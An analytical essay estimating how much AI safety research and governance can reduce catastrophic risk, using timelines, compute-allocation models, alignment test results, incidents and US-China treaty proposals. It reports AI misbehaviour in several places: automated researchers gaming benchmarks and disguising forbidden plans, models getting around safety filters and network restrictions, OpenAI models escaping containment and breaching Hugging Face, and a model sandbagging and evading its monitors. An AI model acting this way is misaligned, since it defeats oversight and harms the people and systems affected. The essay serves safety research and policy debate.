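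Ord's advice depended on human-level AI being decades away. In the survey he used, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers gave the same chance by 2050, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. By 2026, the earlier date was only 14 years away, so by Ord's reasoning the time for specific research is now much closer.

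Forecasters still disagree about when AGI, an AI system about as capable as people across most tasks, will arrive. The student's career calculator offers one forecast of around 2033 and another of around 2040. The 2033 forecast comes from the forecasting group Samotsvety. The student dated it to January 2026, but a member of the group wrote that it was from 2023 and out of date, and recommended the AI Futures Project's forecasts instead. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord now argues that the evidence cannot settle the date, and that people should spread their efforts across early and late possibilities.

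The student, graduating in 2029, would have 3.6 working years before a 2033 deadline. The student assumed that a new researcher produces 30% as much as an average one for two years, 70% for the next two and 80% after that, so those 3.6 years equal 1.7 years of average output. A 2040 deadline would allow about 7.3 years of average output. Preparing for a research career is therefore over four times as productive if the later forecast is right.

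We can use the same assumptions to compare training new researchers with relying on existing ones. Suppose an experienced researcher gives up a year of her work to train two people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

| Years until the deadline | Average researcher-years she gives up | Average researcher-years the newcomers add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
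| 10 | 1.0 | 12.0 |

She should do the research herself if she has two years left, and train if she has five or more. If she thinks deadlines of two and ten years are equally likely, she should still train, because she loses little by training if the deadline is near and gains a great deal if it is far. A year of work is worth more if the deadline is near, since the field will have done less by then. But even if it is worth five times as much, she should train unless she is at least 85% sure that she has only two years.

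### What a month of delay is worth

A delay gives every researcher more time, so a one-month delay can be worth far more than one extra researcher's entire career. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. This is in effect a guess that the problem takes 50 years to solve.

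McAleese expected easy discoveries to run out, which would slow progress. But he also expected the number of researchers to grow, and their experiments to become more relevant as the systems in use came to resemble the first superintelligence. He guessed that these effects would roughly balance, so that progress would follow a straight line.

A delay also carries risks, because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. McAleese compared the one-point gain with the risk that a year without superintelligence adds. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century for natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes comes to a negligible 0.0001 percentage points a year. On these figures, a delay makes sense unless all the other dangers together add more than about one percentage point a year.

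If an extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, an extra month lowers it by about 0.08 points. That is roughly the effect of 1,700 research careers, if each lowers the chance by 1 in 2 million. Both the one-point and the 1-in-2-million figures are guesses, so the comparison is rough, but it may explain why some people put more effort into gaining time through politics than into adding researchers.

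An extra month is worth much more in Gan's model of a monthly risk ceiling. If development continues at full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the 18 months before AI surpasses top human experts is 75%. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. A one-month pause at the start, when the systems are still fairly safe, would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points, to 72%. That reduction is about 36 times McAleese's figure. If research were half as productive, the same pause would lower the chance by about 1.5 points. Most of the gap between Gan's and McAleese's estimates comes from their different assumptions about safety research.

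### Dividing a company's computing power

An AI company can also do more safety work without a pause, by taking computing power from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where this computing power should come from. It models the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the reference case, this period lasts 18 months, and the company devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

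The model works as follows:

1. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up capability research, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end.
2. Danger rises with capability. Half of it comes from operating the current system, so it grows with every month that passes. The other half comes from each advance to a stronger system, however long the advance takes.
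3. Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger by the same proportion.
4. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

More computing power for safety brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, for instance because staff learn from systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8% therefore increases the rate of learning by only 36%.

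In the model, a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its 50% share, so no advance arrives late.

| Safety's share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

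All three interventions cost customers the same. Early spending does better because the knowledge is in place before the last three months, when three-quarters of the danger occurs.

If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the last policy in the table lowers it to 14%. The policy removes a little under half of *H* in both cases. That cuts the 25% risk by 11 percentage points, or nearly half, and the 75% risk by 24 points, or about a third.

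These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions. He took the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, interpreted those rules as a 12-month pause at the start, and chose the value for the productivity of safety research that would produce that fall. He did not estimate that productivity from any record of results, so the figure of 51% depends on a forecasting group's opinion about how well safety work would go.

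The advantage of early spending also depends partly on the model's assumption that a 5% share produces as much knowledge in the first month as in the last, although the company has eight times as many chips by the end. Early safety research therefore needs far fewer chips to produce the same knowledge. Gan acknowledges that this saving would disappear if learning also grew with the square root of the company's total computing power. Early knowledge would still protect against more of the danger.

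Halving capability research's share of computing power would also delay the end of the period by 4.1 months, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up but keeps risky systems in operation for longer. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the delay reduces danger overall, and a small transfer from capability research removes 25% more danger than the same transfer from customers. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as that, the transfer from capability research would remove less danger than the one from customers, because people would learn too little in the extra time to offset the longer exposure to risky systems.

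Customers also lose when better AI arrives late. Gan finds that if they could use all the computing power that capability research frees at the end, the computing power for extra safety work should come entirely from their share, because they would lose even more from a delay. If they could use none of it, capability research should give up some computing power too. The answer changes again if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, because slowing it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, though these include free users and internal use. Safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026.

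### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

A regulator has to set rules before anyone has measured this productivity. If the regulator promises both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of at most one year, the companion paper's threshold of 57% of the assumed value is only a minimum, because Gan calculated it as if the company gave all its computing power to safety for 30 months, leaving none for building the AI.

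Gan therefore looks for a plan that would work. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not improve its AI. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then carry out the original 18 months of development with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any plan could keep both.

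At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be confident of the full assumed productivity, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1%. Good evidence about productivity could therefore reduce customers' losses by more than two-thirds, even if it made safety research no more productive.

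Such evidence matters less to a regulator who has not promised to keep risk below a ceiling and wants the lowest risk for a given loss of service to customers. In the allocation paper, Gan tests fixed divisions of computing power under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety research does not also advance capability, a regulator who must choose a division before knowing which assumptions are true ends up with a risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than one who knows. Mistakes can add much more risk when safety research does advance capability: if customers lose 11.5% of their services and can use all the freed computing power, the worst mistake adds 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether safety research advances capability would eliminate that added risk, but knowing whether the research is unproductive would not reduce it.

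## What tests and incidents show about technical safety work

Nobody had measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan had to rely on a forecasting group's opinion. More modest measurements do exist. AI companies publish how often their models deceive people or exceed their permissions in tests, and researchers publish how far new training methods lower those rates. To use these results in a tractability estimate, a reader has to infer that lower failure rates in tests mean less misbehaviour in use, and that less misbehaviour in use means less risk from systems more capable than any yet tested.

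### From a test score to a lower risk

A model that does well in tests may still behave badly in use. Test designers cover only the situations they have thought of. Training can teach a model to handle a test's format without changing how it behaves elsewhere, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Tests also cover far fewer tasks than a model handles in use. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, but ten million tasks in use would produce about 1,000 cases.

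There are other reasons why what holds in present use may not hold for more capable systems. Some failures require abilities that today's models may lack, such as keeping a plan hidden over weeks of work. The new training used to build a stronger system may undo an earlier fix. And a fault that wastes a user's afternoon today could do far more damage in a system that controls more.

Suppose a new method halves the rate at which a model deceives people in tests. A forecaster gives it a 70% chance of working equally well in real use and, if it does, a 40% chance of working equally well in far more capable systems. If she assumes that it otherwise does nothing, she should expect it to remove 14% of the deception in those systems (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4). If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and deception accounts for 2 percentage points of that, the method lowers the risk by about 0.28 points.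 Taking the test result at face value would give a full point. The 50% comes from an experiment, but the 70% and the 40% are her guesses.

### Ten failures and five automated researchers

One experiment comes fairly close to measuring what a known amount of safety work achieves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems could do the work themselves. The three have ties to Anthropic or the University of California, Berkeley. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks already measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, five automated researchers, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each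 round had five steps:

1. An automated researcher reads a survey of earlier work and the results so far, then describes a new method in a short paper before any result is in.
2. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or train on answers from a stronger model.
3. The automated researcher trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
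4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. It disqualifies the method if the model has become clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.
5. The result goes to a shared forum, where the other automated researchers can build on it.

A method's score on each benchmark is its improvement over the untrained model, divided by the largest improvement possible. If it raises a model's result from 60% to 70%, it scores a quarter, because it gained 10 of the 40 points available. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on even one benchmark.

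For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held in Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. Methods that the automated researchers developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, so using varied tests seems to have mattered a great deal.

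These methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to test which parts of their system mattered, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

There is also little evidence from more capable systems. Most of the target models had two to four billion parameters, so even a model 4.7 times as large is small. In an early study of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score on a Petri audit to 65%. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

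Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the automated researchers could revise their ideas after seeing the results and the people could not. The best automated score was also the highest of roughly 150, so some of it was probably luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the 28 participants, with more time, resources and incentive.

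For a tractability estimate, the cost matters more than who won. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five cost $960 for 48 hours. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. The $960 excludes the graphics chips and the work of choosing and checking the benchmarks. Still, a safety budget could now pay for many more attempts to fix failures that benchmarks can measure. How much this lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how much of that risk comes from such failures, which the experiment could not show.

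Chen and colleagues identified cheating by their automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these 39 attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgment on each suspected case, and it could have missed others if it shared a blind spot with the automated researchers. Chen and colleagues add that their automated researchers were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

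### Research that is hard to check

Leike's proposal to hand alignment research over to machines also requires them to succeed at tasks that have no benchmark, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. Chen and colleagues studied only measurable failures and warn that their results may not extend to such tasks.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. A scheming AI system might sabotage the research, or the programme might find no solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, that the research looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. People would then go ahead with the next system, wrongly believing it was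 safe. Cotton-Barratt's threshold model leaves out this problem of recognising a solution.

Producing more proposed solutions does little to help reviewers tell which ones are sound. Suppose one proposal in 100 is sound, and reviewers accept every sound proposal along with 5% of the unsound ones. Only about 17% of the accepted proposals will then be sound. If automated researchers produce ten times as many proposals, the share stays at 17%. If reviewers learn to accept only 0.5% of the unsound ones, it rises to 67%. Once proposals are easy to produce, extra money may therefore do more good if it is spent on better checking.

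Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as failures get harder to study. Their automated researchers could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. A failure that appears only after days of work by an AI agent would take many long runs to observe even once. Capability research, where feedback is easier to get, could then advance faster than safety research.

### Misbehaviour outside the tests

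Companies can monitor their own models in use to check whether they behave as they did in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, gives results from both testing and monitoring. Opus 5 had the best scores of any Anthropic model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through simulated situations. When Anthropic's staff used it, monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain improper access to a service. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and were apparently meant to finish the user's task. Monitoring found no malicious acts or attempts to evade oversight.

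The rate is low, but Anthropic says it is comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model with worse audit scores. So although test results improved, this kind of misbehaviour did not clearly become less common in use. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic gives only an upper limit for events this rare, and staff may have given the two models different work.

A much more serious failure occurred the same month. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main cause was an unreleased, highly capable research model. The models had reduced safeguards, but nobody had asked them to take these actions,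 which OpenAI described as misaligned with the tasks it had set.

The incident shows that a leading developer's containment failed against models that existed in 2026, so it should raise most people's estimates of the baseline risk. Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from one incident, especially one that happened under reduced safeguards.

The attack's implications for tractability are less obvious. The security news site CyberScoop (2026) reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. If a few more people reading the logs would have prevented the attack, extra safety work could achieve a lot at low cost. But if OpenAI overlooked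 the signs because it was rushing to develop its models, better detection tools would have changed little.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore does not cover most of the period in which OpenAI missed the warning signs, and the main source for that period is OpenAI's own account.

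### Higher scores and a worse rating

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk worsened while its models' test scores improved. In July, it rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low, though higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, one step worse on Anthropic's scale. Yet Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it was also much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits.

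Anthropic had already lowered its confidence three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the change did not come from a bad result for Opus 5.5. Anthropic explained that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. It gave these incidents more weight than the better scores, which is reasonable if the incidents showed that models can do things the audits had not looked for. Anthropic has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests.

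The rating rests on several judgments, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states separately. They include that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The report also lists limitations, including that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Sudden changes would make findings about current models weaker evidence about more capable ones, and unnoticed test recognition would make test results weaker evidence about how models behave in use.

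Anthropic saw signs that Opus 5 recognised when it was being tested, though fewer than in some other recent models. To make the tests harder to recognise, Anthropic used real company code and material from real working sessions. It thought that the model's recognition of tests was unlikely to have changed its overall conclusions.

Few outsiders can check such conclusions. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested how much it might speed up AI research but did not assess its alignment. A single audit score can also hide weaknesses. When Anthropic tested how its models behave as agents without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

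Anthropic attaches no overall probability to "very low" or "low", so these terms are also hard to use in a tractability estimate. Readers can tell that the company became less confident, but not whether the risk it had in mind doubled or grew tenfold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. He also thinks the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose someone thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2% a year. A year without a disaster is 98% likely in the first case and 99.8% likely in the second, so it lowers the probability of the 2% case only from 50% to 49.5%.

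### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs of deception or sabotage. How well this works depends on how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had better alignment scores than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within its permissions better than Sol and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage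 tasks unnoticed. OpenAI called the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

The loss of monitorability also makes the lower number of flags weaker evidence that the newer model behaves better. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases, while the newer one received 40 flags. If the monitors still catch 80% of cases, the newer model misbehaved 50 times. If they now catch only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as the older model. OpenAI points out that its worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that the monitors miss as much in ordinary work. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

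An improvement in alignment could leave the overall risk unchanged if oversight became less reliable. Suppose the chance that alignment fails drops from 20% to 10%, but the chance that oversight also fails when alignment does rises from 30% to 60%. The chance that both fail stays at 6%, though a forecaster who looked only at alignment would conclude that safety work had halved the risk.

Some experts worry more about later models. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard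 for keeping reasoning monitorable. If companies abandon readable reasoning because other designs are cheaper, a safeguard that works now may be unavailable for the systems that need it most. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

### Safer methods or better models

A newer model can also score better on a safety test just because it is more capable. For example, a model that understands questions better will make fewer false statements even if nobody has worked on its honesty. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models and found that scores on many benchmarks correlated closely with both general ability and the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

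Estimating tractability requires comparing results with what would have happened without new safety work. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a safety test, up from 60%, and a model of its ability would have scored 75% without any new safety work. The whole 20-point gain may reflect a safer model, which would lower the baseline risk, but only 5 of those points are evidence of what safety work can do. Crediting safety work with all 20 would overestimate its effect fourfold.

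Comparisons between successive commercial models rarely show how much of an improvement came from safety work and how much from greater capability. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes in both its training data and its grading of the model's behaviour, but Astra is also more capable than Sol. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative because it compared each small model with the same model after half an hour of extra training, and barred the use of answers from stronger models. The gains must therefore have come from the methods, apart from any luck in the scores. The experiment did not show whether more capable models would have lost some of the same faults anyway.

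Measures that do not improve with capability are more useful for this purpose. OpenAI's more capable model was less monitorable. Opus 5 invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, even though it was more accurate overall. If researchers reversed either trend while models kept getting more capable, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to general progress.

### How far one success should move an estimate

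Suppose a forecaster thinks she is equally likely to be in an easy world or a hard one. In the easy world, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and doubling safety work would lower it by 2 percentage points. In the hard world, the risk is 50%, and doubling safety work would lower it by only half a percentage point. She then learns that a new training method has reduced a well-understood failure in a current model.

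She would expect this result in either world, because even if superintelligence is very hard to align, researchers can probably still correct simple faults in today's models. If the chance of success was 95% in the easy world and 80% in the hard one, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of the easy world:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

The success raises her estimate of the chance that she is in the easy world by only four percentage points. A failure would have lowered it by 30, because failure was four times as likely in the hard world (20%) as in the easy one (5%).

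| What she learns | Probability of the easy world | Expected risk | Expected reduction from doubling safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 27.5% | 1.25 points |
| One success | 54% | 25.6% | 1.31 points |
| Ten independent successes | 85% | 11.8% | 1.77 points |
| One failure | 20% | 41.0% | 0.80 points |
| Success in a more demanding test | 78% | 15.0% | 1.67 points |

Chen and colleagues succeeded against ten failures, but the forecaster should not treat these as ten independent successes. The same automated system found all the methods, the target models were all small, and benchmarks already existed for every failure. If all ten results depended on those shared conditions, together they would give her little more evidence than a single result.

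A method would pass the more demanding test in the table 70% of the time in the easy world but only 20% of the time in the hard one. For example, researchers could choose a method in advance, apply it unchanged to a much more capable model, and have outsiders look for failures that nobody had trained against. One success on such a test would move her estimate almost as far as ten independent successes on ordinary tests.

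Incidents belong in the same calculation. If she thinks something like the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely in the hard world, then one ordinary success and that incident together would lower her probability of the easy world to 37%. If she thinks it was equally likely in both worlds, because careless security could have caused it in either, it should not change her estimate.

She also needs to know how many attempts went unreported. Suppose ten teams each tried the more demanding test independently, and she hears only that at least one of them succeeded. That was almost certain in the easy world and 89% likely in the hard one, so the news should raise her probability of the easy world only from 50% to 53%.

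## Whether governments and companies can slow or direct AI development

Researchers who find a better safety method can't make a company use it, or make its rivals wait until it is ready. A law, a treaty or a company's own commitment might. People who work for such a policy reduce the risk of catastrophe by

Δp × (R₀ − R₁)

Here Δp is how much their work raises the probability that governments or companies adopt the policy, R₀ is the risk without the policy, and R₁ is the risk with it. If a campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 10% to 12%, and the treaty would cut the risk from 30% to 10%, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 percentage points.

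### Signing a treaty and keeping to it

That calculation assumes everyone who signs the treaty obeys it. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance the parties comply for long enough, and that if they don't, the risk rises to 35% because both sides resume the race with more computing power than before. The expected risk after signing is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35%, or 20%, so the campaign lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. If the chance of lasting compliance were below 20%, signing the treaty would make a catastrophe more likely.

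The treaty's effect on risk needs a separate estimate, because a treaty that everyone obeys may still restrict the wrong thing. Comparing a world that signs with one that doesn't can overstate this effect. Governments usually sign a strict treaty because something has frightened them, and frightened governments would have taken some precautions anyway. If the risk is 30% with neither the precautions nor the treaty, 20% with the precautions alone, and 10% with both, the treaty lowers the risk by only 10 points.

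### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks five possible responses by the political will behind them. More political will gives developers more lead time, which is the months or years they can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

| Plan | Political will | Lead time | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | They invest heavily in safety and develop more capable AI slowly |
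| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | They focus on safety while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading AI company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months | They work on misalignment, then quickly hand over to AI systems, perhaps with makeshift methods |
| D | Very little outside a small team at the company | Less than under C | The team uses limited computing power to reduce risk and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
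| E | Almost none | Little or none | People try to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk by 0.01 × (75 − 7), or 0.68 percentage points.

Few campaigns could achieve a move from E to A directly, because AI companies, the US government and the Chinese government would all have to change course, and engineers would have to build ways for each side to check on the other. Most campaigns change one of these things. Employees who persuade their company to fund a small safety team might move it from E to D, and a law that required the company to use its lead over competitors to work on safety might move it from D to C.

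Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 45% under Plan D and 25% under Plan C. Moving one percentage point of probability from D to C then lowers the risk by 0.2 points, less than a third of the reduction from moving one point from E to A. But a campaign that could move five points from D to C would lower the risk by one point. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on advancing Plans C and D, which gives company staff and leaders a large role.

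### A deal between the United States and China

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan used, published a detailed proposal in the spirit of Greenblatt's Plan A. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story that its authors offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, gave more detail in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It would work as follows:

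1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres large enough to need their own power plants.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that inspectors from both sides can enter.
4. Companies publish their training methods and research activity. Both governments forbid a rapid intelligence explosion and raise the permitted level of capability at the same pace.
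5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Developers keep these systems in secure data centres, where other AI systems watch them, and set them to work on alignment.
6. Developers build superintelligence only once they are confident that they can align it. If they aren't, the pause continues.

The authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Even if they did, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. That is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but Greenblatt estimated only the risk of an AI takeover, and the AI Futures Project also worries about world war and dictatorship.

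Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. If the risk without a deal is 60%, a 10% chance of a deal lowers the overall risk only to 55.5%. Each further percentage point in the chance of a deal would lower the overall risk by 0.45 points. The 5% to 20% range doesn't show how much campaigning would change the chance of a deal, so it is not an estimate of Δp.

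The project has also run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already agreed informally to try something like Plan A. These went better on average, but some still went badly. In roughly two, the players limited computing power without making research transparent, and made little progress on alignment. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over. In another, the AI systems were aligned but the US president became a dictator. The exercises are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, but they can't show how often it would, because the players decide what each government does and whoever plays the AI systems decides whether they are aligned.

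### Whether anyone could enforce it

The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one or two years. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is less optimistic. He points out that, by the project's own account, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, and work on large-scale monitoring and physical inspection has not begun or is behind schedule. He also disputes Alexander's claim that the deal requires no trust. Each government would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the people who decide what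 counts as a violation. It would also have to trust the other side not to use inspections for spying.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack thinks some AI agreements are workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Plan A avoids much of that difficulty by focusing on data centres.

Kokotajlo argues that people who fear a secret project could build superintelligence should fear an open race even more. If a hidden project with about 1% of the world's chips could do it in two years, companies with far more chips could do it in a few months. This is a good argument that an imperfect agreement is better than none, but it doesn't show that the agreement would last. Alexander reports an estimate that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence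 explosion. But if algorithms became ten times more efficient, those chips could do what 15% of the world's chips can do today.

For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to monitor research as well as chips. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors might have a manageable number of projects to watch. That could change once AI systems do the research. Plan A also slows work on algorithms, but it requires companies to publish their methods, which a secret project could copy. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic said they would prefer to restrict the spread of new ideas. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if people wanted them, but warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

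A collapse of the deal would be especially dangerous after several years of building data centres. In Kokotajlo's example, developers who are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away with the chips available by 2033. Under Plan A, each country could therefore destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. The chips might need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them with less risk of starting a world war.

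The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments probably wouldn't accept this. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether a research project was dangerous. A government might also destroy its rival's data centres for another reason, such as economic advantage. The deal has no procedure for settling disputes before a government attacks. In one episode, US regulators want to ban a Chinese company's discovery, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a joint ban. A co-author of the plan replied that even this would be better than the current situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one.

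### Stopping sooner

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to stop AI from becoming more capable before it can automate AI research. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic calculations it takes.

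| | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Proposed halt |
|---|---|---|
| Where development stops | At AI about as capable as the best human experts | Before AI can automate AI research |
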